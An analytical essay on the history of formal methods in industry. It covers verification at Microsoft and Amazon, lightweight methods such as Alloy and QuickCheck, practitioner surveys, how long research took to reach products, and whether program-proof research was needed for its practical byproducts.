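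In 2025 Microsoft described a plan to rewrite parts of SymCrypt, its main cryptographic library, in Rust. Its researchers translate the Rust code into Lean, which de Moura began at Microsoft, and prove that the code follows the published standard. Much of the work on Everest's C code went into proofs about memory. Rust's compiler checks most of the memory properties, so the researchers can concentrate on the arithmetic in their Lean proofs.

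### Designs at Amazon

Amazon first applied formal methods to designs rather than code. Since 2011, its engineers have used TLA+, Leslie Lamport's language for describing a system as a set of states and permitted steps. Huisman and colleagues attribute this to the promises in AWS's customer contracts. The engineers run a model checker on a small version of the system, with perhaps three servers.

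Chris Newcombe and colleagues described the results in 2015. One engineer had already tested the replication system of DynamoDB, an Amazon database, by injecting faults, and had written informal proofs about it. He then wrote a TLA+ model of under a thousand lines. The model checker found a sequence of failures and recoveries that could lose customers' data. The shortest such sequence had 35 steps. A random test with only two equally likely choices at each step would follow that exact sequence about once in 34 billion runs. Design reviews, code reviews and testing had all missed the bug.

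Newcombe and colleagues acknowledge that checking a design doesn't show that the code follows it. They also list one model that missed a bug because nobody had specified that kind of property to check, which is unusually frank for a company paper. Engineers at all levels could get useful results from TLA+ after two or three weeks of learning it. To win engineers over, its advocates avoided the word "verification" and presented it as a way to debug designs.

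Marc Brooker and Ankush Desai updated this account in 2025. Some AWS teams now use P, a language closer to ordinary programming. Desai and others first developed it at Microsoft, where it helped with the Windows 8 USB drivers. AWS also relies on fuzzing, simulation and lighter checks, including those on ShardStore, a storage system. Brooker and Desai emphasize speed as well as safety. Modelling the commit protocol of Aurora, another database, let engineers cut it from two network round trips to one and a half without losing its safety properties. Such a gain is easier to justify to managers than the prevention of a failure.

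### Access policies and the authorization engine

AWS customers write policies that state who may do what with their data, and a mistake can make private files public. Zelkova, a tool that AWS researchers described in 2018, compares policies by translating them into formulas for SMT solvers. Suppose policy A lets a contractor read any file whose name begins with `reports/`. Policy B sets the company's limit, which is that he may read anything except files whose names begin with `payroll/`. The solver looks for a request that A allows and B forbids. None exists, because no name can begin with both prefixes, so A stays within the limit. If someone changes A to allow every file, the solver finds a request that breaks the limit, such as one to read `payroll/may`.

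Each customer's question differs, but the form is always the same, so AWS could build it into its services. Customers do not need to know that a solver is involved. In 2022 Neha Rungta of AWS reported a billion solver queries a day. That is impressive evidence of automation, but it does not measure how many leaks the queries prevented.

The engine that applies these policies decides about a billion requests a second. A team spent four years rebuilding it in Dafny and proving that the new code meets its specification, then deployed it in 2024. The specification had to match what the old engine did, since customers depended on its behaviour. To check this, the team compared the two engines on 10¹⁵ real requests, about twelve days of traffic at that rate. AWS reports that the new engine is three times as fast and that there were no incidents during the change.

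Dafny came from Microsoft. Byron Cook joined Microsoft's driver team in 2002 and later led automated reasoning at AWS, and Leino and de Moura also moved from Microsoft to Amazon. Part of the benefit of Microsoft's research therefore went to a competitor, and an assessment of Microsoft's products alone would miss it.

Since 2024 AWS has also offered automated reasoning checks on the output of AI systems. A customer uploads a document, such as a leave policy, and a language model turns it into logical rules for the customer to review. Suppose the policy requires a year of service for parental leave, and a chatbot tells an employee hired eight months ago that she qualifies. A language model translates this answer into logic too, and a solver reports the contradiction.

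Amazon claims "up to 99%" verification accuracy, which is a best-case figure. The solver's reasoning is exact, but a language model wrote the formulas it reasons about. Writing them still involves the informal step that De Millo and colleagues complained about, and the model now does part of it.

### What the companies proved and what they left out

| Work | Property | Who paid | Left out or dropped |
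|---|---|---|---|
| Static Driver Verifier | Drivers follow the interface rules | Microsoft | Most concurrency and complex data; later the tool itself |
| Hyper-V | The hypervisor works correctly | Microsoft and the German state | The proof of the whole system |
| Everest | Cryptography and parsers meet their specifications | Microsoft, Inria and universities | Wide use of the complete HTTPS replacement |
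| TLA+ models | Designs keep their promises | Amazon | Proofs about the code |
| Policy checks | One policy allows no more than another | Amazon | Whether the limit is the right one |
| Authorization engine | The engine meets a full specification | Amazon | A proof of the old engine's code |

The lasting successes mostly had a narrow property to check, a costly failure to prevent, and a tool that fitted into work people were already doing. Hyper-V had only the costly failure to prevent. Its developers would also have had to maintain the annotations as the code changed, as the researchers hoped they would.

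The authorization engine doesn't fit the first condition, because its specification covers everything it does. But the old engine had answered the same questions for years, so the team could test the specification against it. Published standards serve a similar purpose in cryptography. The first condition may really be that people can easily check whether the specification is right, and specifying a narrow property is the most common way to meet it.

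These conditions come mainly from successes, so they deserve caution. Static Driver Verifier met all three and Microsoft still retired it.

None of the accounts has a control group, such as similar teams that spent the same money on testing. Gleirscher, Foster and Woodcock observe in *New Opportunities for Integrated Formal Methods* (2019) that even the empirical studies that found formal methods good at detecting errors have had controversial designs. I'd trust the company reports most where the writers had little reason to make the result look better, as with the retirement of the driver tool or the unfinished Hyper-V proof. Their forecasts deserve less trust. Ball and colleagues predicted in 2004 that checking tools for partial specifications would be widely used across the software industry within five years, but Huisman and colleagues were still looking for systematic use of formal methods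 in 2020.

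## Surveys and trials: partial specification and lightweight formal methods

Microsoft's driver rules and Amazon's TLA+ models each describe only part of a system. The engineers stopped there for practical reasons, but some researchers had recommended partial specification on principle since 1996. That year, Daniel Jackson and Jeannette Wing's *Lightweight formal methods* argued that the field was spreading its effort too thinly. It said that a proof usually costs about ten times as much as its specification, and that many projects can't afford even the specification.

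Jackson and Wing wanted to limit the language, the model and the analysis. Languages such as Z could express almost any mathematical statement, so tools could do little beyond checking types. Jackson and Wing preferred weaker languages designed for automatic analysis. They thought people should model only the details that bear on a risk named in advance, and that the analysis should look for errors rather than proofs, because most specifications contain errors. A large system would then need several partial specifications, and Jackson and Wing admitted that nobody understood well how to combine them.

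This approach gives up the guarantee, since a design may still be wrong even when the analysis finds no errors. Critics often objected that it reduces analysis to testing. Jackson and Wing replied that the main fault of testing is that it misses so many bugs, and that an exhaustive search of an enormous number of cases finds bugs much more reliably than a small sample does. That is a good answer if most errors show up in at least one of the cases searched.

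### Alloy and the Chord protocol

Jackson's design language Alloy assumes that most design flaws show up in small examples. The user describes objects and the relations between them and states a property. The analyser looks for a counterexample within a limited scope, such as at most five objects of each kind. Jackson explains in *Alloy* (2019) that five objects allow 25 possible links in one relation, so even a small design with five relations has about 10³⁷ states. Alloy turns the question into a formula for a SAT solver, which can usually answer it after examining a tiny part of that space.

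Jackson calls the bet the small scope hypothesis. Researchers have supported it by repeating an analysis in several scopes and finding that a small scope would have revealed every bug they discovered. This support is weaker than it sounds, because the comparison could not include bugs that need a larger scope than anyone tried.

The best-known case concerns Chord, a 2001 protocol that lets many computers share a table of data without a central server. Each computer, or node, has a number and points to the node with the next higher number. The highest points back to the lowest, so the nodes form a ring. Each node also keeps at least one spare pointer, to the node after next, in case the next node fails. The Chord papers advertised "provable correctness", and the 2001 paper was the fourth most cited in computer science for several years.

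Pamela Zave of AT&T described the Chord protocol in about 100 lines of Alloy. In *Using Lightweight Modeling To Understand Chord* (2012), she reported that the nodes could fail to repair the ring, and that the 2001 version could violate each of the seven properties the Chord researchers had claimed would always hold. Her simplest example of a permanent break in the ring begins with two nodes.

1. Nodes 25 and 60 point to each other. In a ring of two, the node after next is the node itself, so each one's spare pointer leads back to itself.
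2. Nodes 31 and 19 join. Node 25 now points to 31 and node 60 points to 19, but 25 and 60 have not yet updated their spare pointers.
3. Nodes 31 and 19 fail. Nodes 25 and 60 fall back on their spare pointers, so each now points to itself.

The network has split into two rings of one node each, and neither node has a pointer to the other. The Chord papers assumed that a node always has at least one live node on its list, but that doesn't help here, because each node is the live node on its own list.

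Alloy could handle networks of five to eight nodes but only sequences of fewer than five events, while a typical counterexample took about 20. So Zave found the long sequences by hand, working backwards from a broken state, and then used Alloy to confirm them.

Critics said that the flaws were obvious and every implementer had fixed them, or that they would almost never cause trouble. Zave (2016), in *Reasoning about Identifier Spaces*, replied that some published implementations still had the flaws. David Wetherall, who wrote the public review of her 2012 paper, thought it was unclear whether they mattered in practice, since working systems have to survive worse failures and may have other ways to repair a ring. Nobody seems to have measured how often real networks broke this way.

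The case is better evidence about how people check proofs. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis trusted a community of readers to find the errors, and Chord had an unusually large one, yet the errors took about ten years to surface. (Many of those readers presumably wanted to use the protocol and never looked at the proof.)

Zave's own work needed correcting too. In 2012 she assembled a version of Chord that she said might be correct. By 2016 she had found another flaw. A network can't safely start from a single node, because new nodes may fill their successor lists with copies of that node and lose contact when it fails. She published a corrected protocol with a hand proof for networks of any size and an Alloy check for small ones. In *How to Make Chord Correct*, she later replaced a faulty step in the hand proof, though the theorem stood.

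Developers at Amazon, which uses TLA+, credit Zave's discovery with convincing them that formal methods could work on real distributed systems. The analysis therefore also benefited people who never used Alloy or Chord.

### Random tests of a stated property

Koen Claessen and John Hughes took partial analysis further in 2000 with QuickCheck, a tool for the language Haskell. The programmer writes a property, and QuickCheck tests it on random inputs. This approach is now called property-based testing. Here is a faulty sorting function and one property it should have:

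```
sort []       = []
sort (p : xs) = sort [x | x <- xs, x < p] ++ [p] ++ sort [x | x <- xs, x > p]

sameLength :: [Int] -> Bool
sameLength xs = length (sort xs) == length xs
```

`sort` takes the first number, p, and puts the smaller numbers before it and the larger ones after it, sorting each group the same way. A second copy of p is neither smaller nor larger, so `sort` drops it. The property `sameLength` requires that sorting not change a list's length.

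QuickCheck tries 100 random lists by default, and the test might fail on 7, −3, 12, 7, 0. Later versions then shrink the failing input. They remove numbers as long as the test still fails, which leaves 7, 7. They also try replacing one 7 with a simpler number, but the test passes on 0, 7, so they stop. The programmer gets a two-number list, which makes the mistake easier to find.

The property took one line to write, but a function that returned its input unsorted would pass. Random testing also lacks Alloy's exhaustive search, so it may miss a bug that only a rare input triggers. But the programmer can test the real code without building a model of it.

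### The ShardStore trial

Amazon engineers used random testing of this kind on a much larger program, ShardStore, a new part of Amazon's S3 storage service. *Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key-Value Storage Node* (Bornholt, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) describes the work. ShardStore has over 40,000 lines of Rust, according to a 2021 post by an Amazon colleague on the blog muratbuffalo. The team was adding features throughout and, according to the abstract of a talk on the work, didn't aim for full verification. They divided correctness into separate properties and chose a tool for each.

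The specification is a reference model, a far simpler program that should give the same answers. A test runs the same random sequence of operations on ShardStore and on the model, and compares their contents after each step. The conference slides (2021) give an example in which the first operation stores 5 under the name `a`, the second makes ShardStore reclaim unused disk space, and the third deletes `a`. The model holds `a = 5` after each of the first two operations, since reclaiming space shouldn't affect anyone's data. If ShardStore had lost the value while reclaiming space, the comparison after the second operation would fail. Engineers ran small numbers of tests on their own machines and many more before deployment.

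Because the model is ordinary code, people without training in formal methods could maintain it. They wrote 20 per cent of the model code, and a third of the engineers wrote new models or checks. This addresses the problem of keeping a specification up to date while the program changes, which the Hyper-V researchers only hoped to solve. Maintenance by non-experts also matters because AWS said stronger methods were hard to use on S3, where the code changed quickly and large specifications needed experts to write them.

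Bornholt and colleagues report that the work kept 16 issues from reaching production, including some that arise only when a computer crashes at a bad moment or several operations overlap. Such faults are hard to find by ordinary testing, so it would probably have missed some of the 16. But no second team tested the same code by other means, and the people who counted the issues had also built the method.

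### What practitioners say

Jim Woodcock and colleagues published the most cited survey in 2009, covering 62 industrial projects that had used formal methods. In 92 per cent of them, respondents said that quality had improved. About three times as many projects reported saving time as losing it, and about five times as many reported lower costs as higher ones. But roughly half reported no effect on time or cost, or had no data.

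Surveys could produce results like these even if formal methods usually disappointed people. Suppose 100 projects try them and 40 benefit. If half of the successful teams answer a questionnaire but only a tenth of the others do, the researchers hear about 20 successes and 6 failures, a success rate of 77 per cent instead of 40. People from a failed project may have changed jobs or may not want to discuss it. Teams that considered formal methods and decided against them aren't in the sample. The answers about cost are also weak because respondents were comparing their project with a hypothetical version that didn't use formal methods.

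Two surveys from 2020 asked about attitudes to formal methods and obstacles to their use. Hubert Garavel, Maurice ter Beek and Jaco van de Pol questioned 130 leading experts. About seven in ten said engineers' lack of training was holding back adoption, and about two thirds pointed to academic tools that nobody maintains professionally. Mario Gleirscher and Diego Marmsoler received 216 responses from people who work on critical systems. They tended to find formal methods useful and intended to use them more, but did not find them easy to use.

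I trust the answers about obstacles more than those about benefits, since people who like formal methods have little reason to exaggerate the difficulties. Gleirscher and colleagues, who also reviewed the older surveys, list the same complaints: the methods are hard to learn, hard to fit into existing work, expensive, and difficult to maintain. The experts and the practitioners may also be describing the same problem, since users can feel they need a course to use a tool that its designer finds easy.

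Huisman and colleagues estimate that turning requirements into formal statements can take about 30 per cent of a project's time before anyone writes code, an obstacle that better tools would not remove. They expect the later phases to go faster, but a manager has to accept the delay first. All of these surveys predate AI systems that can write proofs, so the answers about how much work proving takes may be out of date, but the same reasoning does not apply to the work of deciding what to prove.

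### Who writes the specification now

AI systems now write a great deal of code that nobody reads closely. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, argues that the main problem is therefore to find out what the user meant and write it in a form that a machine can check. Suppose a user asks for a program that removes duplicates from a list. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, the program could return 1, 2, 3, 4, which keeps one copy of each number, or 1, 3, 4, which drops every number that appears more than once. Lahiri expects a typical model to choose the first without asking. If the same model also writes the specification, it may make the same choice again, and the proof will then succeed even if the user wanted the second.

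Lahiri's group built a tool, TiCoder, that uses the ambiguity to decide what to ask. It has a model write several versions of the program, finds inputs for which their outputs differ, and asks the user whether a particular output is right. In a trial, 15 professional developers judged AI-written code correctly 84 per cent of the time with TiCoder and 40 per cent without it. The effect is large, but the trial was small, used short benchmark tasks, and was run by the tool's designers.

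AI can also write specifications directly. Conditions that language models wrote from descriptions of code caught one in eight real bugs in a collection from large Java projects. Lahiri's colleagues used AI agents to turn the prose of 20 network standards into precise format descriptions, from which Microsoft's EverParse generates verified code. Most requests for software, though, don't come with a written standard.

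Lahiri emphasizes that only the user can say whether a specification is right. Even expert reviewers can misjudge a specification. GPT-4 wrote one for a program that finds the numbers two lists have in common, requiring every number in the result to appear in both lists and no number to appear twice. Reviewers labelled it "strong", but an empty result satisfies it for any two lists, so a program that always returned an empty result could have come with a valid, machine-checked proof. The specification should also have required every number that is in both lists to appear in the result.

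Lahiri found the error with an automatic check that takes a correct answer, alters it and tests whether the specification still accepts it. For example, the correct answer for the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4 is 2, 3, so a good specification should reject an empty list. Across the collection, this method exposed three wrong labels and two inconsistent specifications that people had missed. The method needs some correct answers to start from, so it moves part of the burden to whoever supplies them.

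### False confidence

Critics of partial specification worry that people who hear a program is "verified" may stop testing it or trust it in situations the specification never covered. A partial guarantee could then leave them worse off than no guarantee, because without one they would have stayed careful.

Jackson and Wing replied that nobody should start a specification until they know which risks it is for and "in which respects it will inevitably prove inadequate". This works if the program's users also see the list of omissions, but in practice more people are likely to hear that the program was "verified" than to see that list. The better reply is that complete proofs carry the same danger. The Chord papers claimed correctness outright, and engineers who relied on that claim had less warning than users of Alloy, whose checks are openly limited to a scope.

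Jackson also thinks people overrate checking as a way to prevent failures, since designs mostly fail because of requirements nobody had thought of. He came to value Alloy as much for producing examples as for checking properties. When he modelled a browser's defence against forged requests, an early run produced a web page containing the request that had fetched it. This impossible result showed him that he had left a rule out of the model.

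## Dated histories: how long research took to reach industry

Amazon's engineers built their ShardStore tests on a method that Claessen and Hughes had published 21 years earlier. Researchers have tried to find out whether gaps that long are normal by following ideas forward from their first statement or by tracing successful products back to their origins.

### Six phases and seventeen years

Samuel Redwine and William Riddle published the best-known forward study, *Software Technology Maturation*, in 1985. They studied the histories of about fifteen technologies, including Unix, structured programming, compilers and formal verification. They divided each history into six phases and dated the event that ended each one, according to Locklear's *Software Technology Maturation and Software Security* (2019).

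1. Basic research ends when someone states the problem clearly or has the key idea.
2. Concept formulation ends with a paper or demonstration that presents a clear solution.
3. Development ends when a usable version exists.
4. Internal exploration ends when people outside the developers' group start using it.
5. External exploration ends when there is substantial evidence that it is valuable.
6. Popularization has two milestones, use by 40 per cent and then 70 per cent of the community.

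In *Understanding and Improving Technology Transfer in Software Engineering*, Pfleeger (1998) reports that technologies typically took 15 to 20 years to become ready for popularization, with a mean of 17, a minimum of 11 and a maximum of 23. Once developed, a technology took another 7.5 years on average to become widely available. Pfleeger reads the 23 years as starting at concept formulation, while Locklear reads them as starting at basic research.

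By 1985 only six of the technologies had reached popularization, the last phase, and formal verification was not one of them. The mean time to popularization therefore seems to come from very few cases. Most of the technologies dated from the 1960s and 1970s, so any of those that needed 30 years would not have reached popularization by 1985.

Pfleeger criticises Redwine and Riddle's loose definition of "technology", which covers processes, standards and products. Their list includes both Unix and an Air Force regulation on software, which the Air Force could order its contractors to follow. Redwine and Riddle were also cautious about their numbers, and thought it would be difficult, if not impossible, to predict one technology's timeline from those of others. They were more confident about the conditions for adoption. Attempts to spread a technology failed without a clearly recognised need,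 committed managers and training, while strong existing demand could make adoption almost immediate.

### Tracing products back to papers

The Impact Project, sponsored by ACM's software engineering group, aimed to replace "conjecture and prejudice" about the value of the field with evidence, and to confirm or refute the claim that research can take 20 years to affect practice (Osterweil, Ghezzi and colleagues, *The Impact Project*). For each report, a team of up to ten people from universities and industry searched the literature and interviewed participants. Michael Mahoney, a historian of technology at Princeton, advised the teams. *Determining the impact of software engineering research on practice* (2008) gives an overview of the project.

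Each team started from a clearly important practice. One chose middleware, the software that lets programs on different computers work together, which had licence sales of about 8.5 billion dollars in 2005. Wolf's *Does Software Engineering Research have Impact on Software Engineering Practice?* shows how the team then worked backwards through standards, papers, prototypes and doctoral theses. The team linked two works if one cited the other, reused its code or concept, or employed its author.

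The remote procedure call lets a program run a function on another computer as if the function were local. Its path from research to industry started with a 1972 paper by David Parnas on specifying the modules of a program, followed by Bruce Nelson's 1981 thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, a published internet standard in 1988 and Microsoft's version in 1992. The delay was 20 years from Parnas's paper to Microsoft's version, but 7 years from Nelson's thesis to the standard.

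The team found that research generally took 15 to 20 years to go from first publication to wide availability in products. This agrees with Redwine and Riddle, but the two results are not fully independent, because the project's members knew the earlier figure and had to decide which paper counted as the first. Wolf also reports that companies tend to credit researchers only for algorithms and code, while researchers tend to think that having the idea first is enough to earn credit. He observes that "a good idea is had more than once", which makes it hard to estimate how much of an outcome depended on a particular piece of research, even when every step connecting the two is well supported.

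### Six byproducts of formal methods

We can apply the same approach to the byproducts described earlier, measuring from the first publication of each idea to the first clear sign that it had reached industry. The exceptions are PSOS, which we measure from the start of the project, and seL4, which we measure to the completed proof.

| Idea | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model checking | 1981, first paper | about 1993, Intel begins property verification | 12 |
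| Abstract interpretation | 1977, the Cousots' theory | 2003, Astrée analyses Airbus flight-control code | 26 |
| ML type inference | 1978, Milner's paper | 2004, Java adds generics | 26 |
| Linear logic | 1987, Girard's paper | 2015, Rust 1.0 | 28 |
| Separation logic | 2001, early papers | 2013, Facebook buys the company behind Infer | 12 |
| Provably secure kernel | 1973, PSOS begins | 2009, proof of seL4 | 36 |

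In these histories, research took a median of 26 years to reach industry, with a range of 12 to 36. The date for Intel is approximate because it comes from the title of Fix (2008), *Fifteen Years of Formal Property Verification in Intel*.

Some of these links are loose. Java's generics let a programmer write one list type that works for any kind of element, with the compiler checking that nobody puts a number in a list of names. Generics come more from ML's polymorphism than from its type inference, since Java in 2004 still made programmers write out most types. Jean-Yves Girard's linear logic requires a proof to use each assumption exactly once. Rust's ownership rule is similar, because once a program hands a value to a new owner, the old name for it stops working. But Rust's reference manual credits its approach to memory to two research languages, ML Kit and Cyclone, and does not list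 linear logic. The last row measures how long a goal took to reach, since PSOS was never finished and other people verified seL4.

Other dates are just as defensible. A history could start later, when the idea took a form close to the one industry adopted, or end later, at an event closer to wide use.

| Idea | Later start | Years to the original end | Later end | Years from the original start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
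| Model checking | 1987, McMillan stores sets of states as formulas | 6 | 2004, second round of commercial tools | 23 |
| Abstract interpretation | 2001, work on Astrée begins | 2 | 2009, AbsInt sells Astrée | 32 |
| ML type inference | 1997, Pizza, a research version of Java with generics | 7 | 2018, Java infers the types of local variables | 40 |
| Linear logic | 2002, Cyclone, a safer dialect of C | 13 | 2021, Android supports Rust | 34 |
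| Separation logic | 2009, a way to analyse each procedure on its own | 4 | 2015, Facebook releases Infer as open source | 14 |
| Provably secure kernel | 1987, proof of the small kernel KIT | 22 | 2014, seL4 becomes open source | 41 |

With the later starts, the median falls to 6.5 years and the range is 2 to 22. With the later ends, the median rises to 33 years and the range is 14 to 41. The median varies by a factor of about five, depending on choices that reasonable people could make either way. Earlier starts are also possible. For example, starting from Hindley's 1969 paper would add nine years to the ML row.

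The delay for model checking depends on which event counts as its arrival in industry. Kurshan's *Evolution of Model Checking into the EDA Industry* (2004) dates the first commercial attempt to 1998 and calls it only barely successful, though customers liked it enough to motivate a second round of products in 2004. O'Leary's *Theorem Proving in Intel Hardware Design* (2009) says Intel had used a combination of model checking and theorem proving in production for the past decade, so since about 1999. Counting from 1981, the delay is 12, 17, 18 or 23 years. Even 23 may be too short if we mean routine use by ordinary engineers. In *Making Formal Property Verification Mainstream* (2022), KiranKumar, Seligman and colleagues, Intel engineers working on graphics chips, list the benefits of formal verification and then ask why adoption is still low.

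In these cases, the first serious user appeared roughly twenty years after the first paper, but usually less than ten years after a funder paid for a working prototype.

### What filled the years

Part of the wait was for faster computers. If computing power at a given price doubled every two years, it grew about 8,000-fold between 1977 and 2003. At that rate, Astrée's analysis of the Airbus program, which took well over an hour in 2003, would have taken more than a year on equipment from 1977, the year of the Cousots' paper, assuming the program had fitted in memory. In 1979, the KSOS team was running its prover overnight for much smaller problems.

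Better algorithms also mattered, and they make the start dates harder to choose. According to *Chips with Confidence*, a talk on verification at Intel, the company checks assertions about chip designs mainly by bounded model checking with SAT solvers. That method dates from the late 1990s, when solvers became fast enough for it, and it works quite differently from the 1981 algorithm. For separation logic, computers were already fast, but industrial use had to wait for a theoretical advance in 2009 that let a tool analyse each procedure separately and so cope with very large programs.

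If Fix's title is right, Intel started property verification about a year before the Pentium division fault of 1994, although people often describe hardware verification as a response to that fault. The fault may still have made managers more willing to pay for verification, and it came well before the production use that O'Leary describes. Similarly, Ariane 5 failed in 1996, five years before work on the Astrée analyser began, and Astrée's first customer was an aircraft maker. A disaster seems to speed up a method that already exists, and it would be hard to show that either of these did more.

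The buyers in these cases had unusual reasons to pay. Intel could not patch chips it had already sold, and Airbus had to satisfy regulators. Most chip companies in 1998 had neither Intel's specialists nor its recent experience. Model checkers were also awkward for them to use, because a checker could handle only one component at a time and someone had to write down what that component should do, which was often unclear from the design documents.

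In several cases, ideas reached industry when their inventors moved there. Wolf calls the movement of people the most successful vehicle for technology transfer, and traces nearly all of the middleware histories to doctoral theses. Nelson took remote procedure calls from Carnegie Mellon to Xerox and then to DEC, where he and a colleague wrote the paper behind Java's version. The same happened in formal methods, where several inventors of Infer's method joined Facebook when it bought their company. Philip Wadler, who had helped design Haskell, also worked on the research that led to Java's generics. This suggests that training people may be a large part of what a research programme contributes, though a list of its tools would not include it.

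### Ideas that never arrived

The first table includes only ideas that reached industry, because the others have no end date. Suppose researchers publish ten ideas in one year. Three reach industry, after 10, 20 and 30 years, and the other seven never do. The median delay for the three is 20 years, but someone who backed all ten would never see most of them reach industry.

Doctors face the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. They count each survivor as having lived at least that long, instead of leaving the survivors out. If we added seven equally old ideas that had not reached industry to the six in the table, more than half of the thirteen would have no end date, and we could not report a median. Such ideas are easy to find, such as Hoare's goal of proving general software correct, which dates from 1969 and is still unmet.

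The Impact Project's teams started with products that had already succeeded. This suited their goal of finding out where successful products came from, but it can't show how likely a new idea is to succeed. Redwine and Riddle's study is better in this respect because it includes technologies that had not finished maturing, although the commonly quoted averages leave those technologies out.

A newer approach starts from research papers. Kotti's 2023 talk *Impact of Software Engineering Research in Practice* describes an analysis of 4,354 patents that cite 1,690 papers from four leading venues, published between 1975 and 2017. With the total number of papers in those venues, one could estimate what share led to a patent. But a citation doesn't show that anyone used the idea, and much of the software in the table, including Rust and Infer, is open source, so patents would be a poor record of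 its spread. The same study surveyed 475 researchers who had written highly cited or award-winning papers, and 26 per cent replied. They had already succeeded by one measure, so the survey is also of little use for studying failures.

### Are the delays getting shorter?

Several recent cases look much faster. Project Everest began in 2016, and Firefox was using some of the project's verified cryptography in 2017. O'Hearn published incorrectness logic in 2019, and Pulse-X was using it to find bugs by 2022. Amazon's rebuilt authorization engine went into service after four years of work.

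These cases can't show that delays have shrunk, because an idea published in 2015 or later can have a delay of at most 11 years by 2026. Slower ideas from the same years haven't reached industry yet. A fairer comparison would measure the share of all ideas from each decade that reached industry within ten years. None of the six in the first table did, but nobody has compiled the full list for any decade, so we don't know the share for the 1980s or for today.

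The recent cases also started from a later point in the research. Everest relied on the SMT solver Z3 and on decades of work on types, and Amazon's engine relied on Dafny. The theory behind Pulse-X came after the practice it justifies. These delays are comparable to those of the later starts in the second table, where the median was already 6.5 years. Lean is a better recent example of something new. De Moura began it in 2013, and Microsoft described its plan to verify SymCrypt with it in 2025. That delay of 12 years is the same as for model checking and separation logic.

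The best reason to expect shorter delays is that the companies that use the research now often employ the researchers. Amazon and Microsoft could put a verified component into service without persuading another company to buy it, and both already had solvers and proof tools in house. AI systems that write proofs may also reduce the labour in the last stage. Neither change does much to shorten the first stage, in which someone has an idea like separation logic and others work out its uses. The last stage can also still be slow. Python switched its default hash functions to Everest's verified code in 2025, eight years after Firefox started using code from the same library.

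## Comparing cases: did the practical results need the grand ambition?

Python could not have had verified hash functions without research on proving software correct. For most other byproducts, it is less clear what programmers would have used without that research. Hoare, who had hoped to see whole systems proved, asked in 1996 why software worked so well without proof.

### Reliability without proof

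Hoare (1996), in *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?*, noted that researchers had wrongly expected errors to limit the size of programs. By crude estimates, delivered programs contained one to ten errors per thousand lines, so a telephone exchange with ten million lines would have had at least 10,000 errors. Yet exchanges with tens of millions of lines ran continuously while engineers made thousands of changes a year. Hoare also cited a count by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, in which software errors accounted for only about ten of several thousand deaths linked to computers.

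He mostly credited methods that other engineers use too. Managers reviewed each stage of a project before allowing the next. Good testers treated a failure as a sign of a problem in how the team worked, as a factory does with a faulty part. Programmers also over-engineered, for example by adding programs that reset suspicious records to safe values, which in one kind of system raised the average time between crashes from hours to months.

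The success of debugging was more puzzling, because fixing bugs one at a time should barely reduce such a large total. Hoare's explanation was that a few bugs cause trouble right away, while a huge number hardly ever do. If users run into 100 rare bugs a year, and each bug appears only once in 5,000 years, the program must contain about 100 × 5,000 = 500,000 of them. Removing a fifth of them at 100 a year would take a thousand years, but each one hardly matters.

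Hoare called this explanation a conjecture and suggested that researchers test it. It assumes that nobody searches for the rare bugs, but attackers do, so it fits a telephone exchange in 1996 better than an Android phone in 2026.

### Hoare's examples of debt to theory

Hoare still concluded that good practice owed a great deal to early theory. He compared the research with President Nixon's campaign to cure cancer within ten years, which he called a total failure that nevertheless contributed to the understanding behind molecular medicine. This applies the precedent argument to another field and leaves the same gap, because he didn't estimate how much of that understanding ordinary medical research would have produced.

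Hoare's programming examples are more specific. One is structured programming, in which programmers use loops and conditions instead of instructions to jump to another line. He says IBM adopted it after a theorem by Corrado Böhm and Giuseppe Jacopini convinced senior managers that programs never need jumps. A program with jumps can be rewritten by numbering its blocks and storing the number of the next block in a variable. A single loop then reads the variable, runs that block and updates the variable until the program finishes. The result is ugly, but it shows that managers could ban jumps without making any task impossible.

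His other examples are type checking, information hiding (keeping one part of a program from accessing another part's internal data) and the language Algol 60. Algol's designers modelled it on mathematical notation, and it had far more influence on later languages than Cobol, which imitated English.

All four examples predate Hoare's 1969 paper. Böhm and Jacopini published their theorem in 1966. Algol 60 already had declared types and hidden local variables, and Simula 67 extended hiding to larger modules. The people behind them used ideas from logic but didn't need the goal of proving whole programs correct. Later research on proofs helped explain why these practices worked. For instance, Hoare points out that a program without jumps has a simpler correctness proof.

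Jones and Thomas give a stronger example of a practice that drew on program proving, based on Jones's memory of conversations with Harlan Mills of IBM. In the early 1970s Mills taught a formal approach to programming in IBM's Federal Systems Division. He persuaded the director to take the first course, so that no manager could claim to be too busy, and most of the development engineers followed. At one point the division asked programmers, as a standard, to note beside each loop why they thought it achieved its aim, which is the method Hoare used on his program for dividing numbers, without the twelve-line proof.

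### Seven results and their alternatives

To judge whether a result needed the grand ambition, it helps to know who produced it, what they wanted, and whether anyone could have reached it another way.

| Result | Who | What they wanted | Another route |
|---|---|---|---|
| lint, 1970s | Stephen Johnson, Bell Laboratories | Warnings about C code that was legal but probably wrong | Warnings from the compiler itself, which came later |
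| Fuzzing, 1990 | Barton Miller and students, University of Wisconsin | To learn why stray characters crashed standard programs | Ordinary testing, which had missed the faults |
| Coverity, from research begun around 2000 | Dawson Engler's group, Stanford | Many real bugs in operating systems | Tools like SLAM |
| Model checking, 1981 | Two groups of verification researchers | Verification without hand-written proofs | Automatic searches of communication protocols |
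| LCF's theorem type, 1970s | Milner's group, Edinburgh | Proofs about programs that didn't fill the memory | De Bruijn's small proof checker |
| Separation logic, about 2001 | John Reynolds, Peter O'Hearn and colleagues | Proofs about programs with pointers | Pointer analysis from compiler research, but only for finding bugs |
| seL4, 2009 | Klein's team, NICTA | A practical kernel with a full proof | None for the proof |

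Fuzzing is the clearest case of a valuable method that did not come from work on program proofs. It began when Miller logged in over a telephone line during a storm and noise on the line crashed the programs he was using. He and his students then fed random characters to about 90 Unix programs. On each version of Unix they tested, roughly a quarter to a third of the programs crashed or hung. They presented the method as a low-effort addition to verification and testing, not a replacement for either.

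Engler's work is more informative, because his group and the SLAM team were checking similar rules at about the same time. The SLAM team wanted proofs, but Engler's group gave up soundness from the start. It added simple checks to a compiler and found hundreds of errors in Linux and other systems. It also found a way to avoid writing some of the rules. For example, if 99 callers check a function's result and one doesn't, the exception is probably a mistake.

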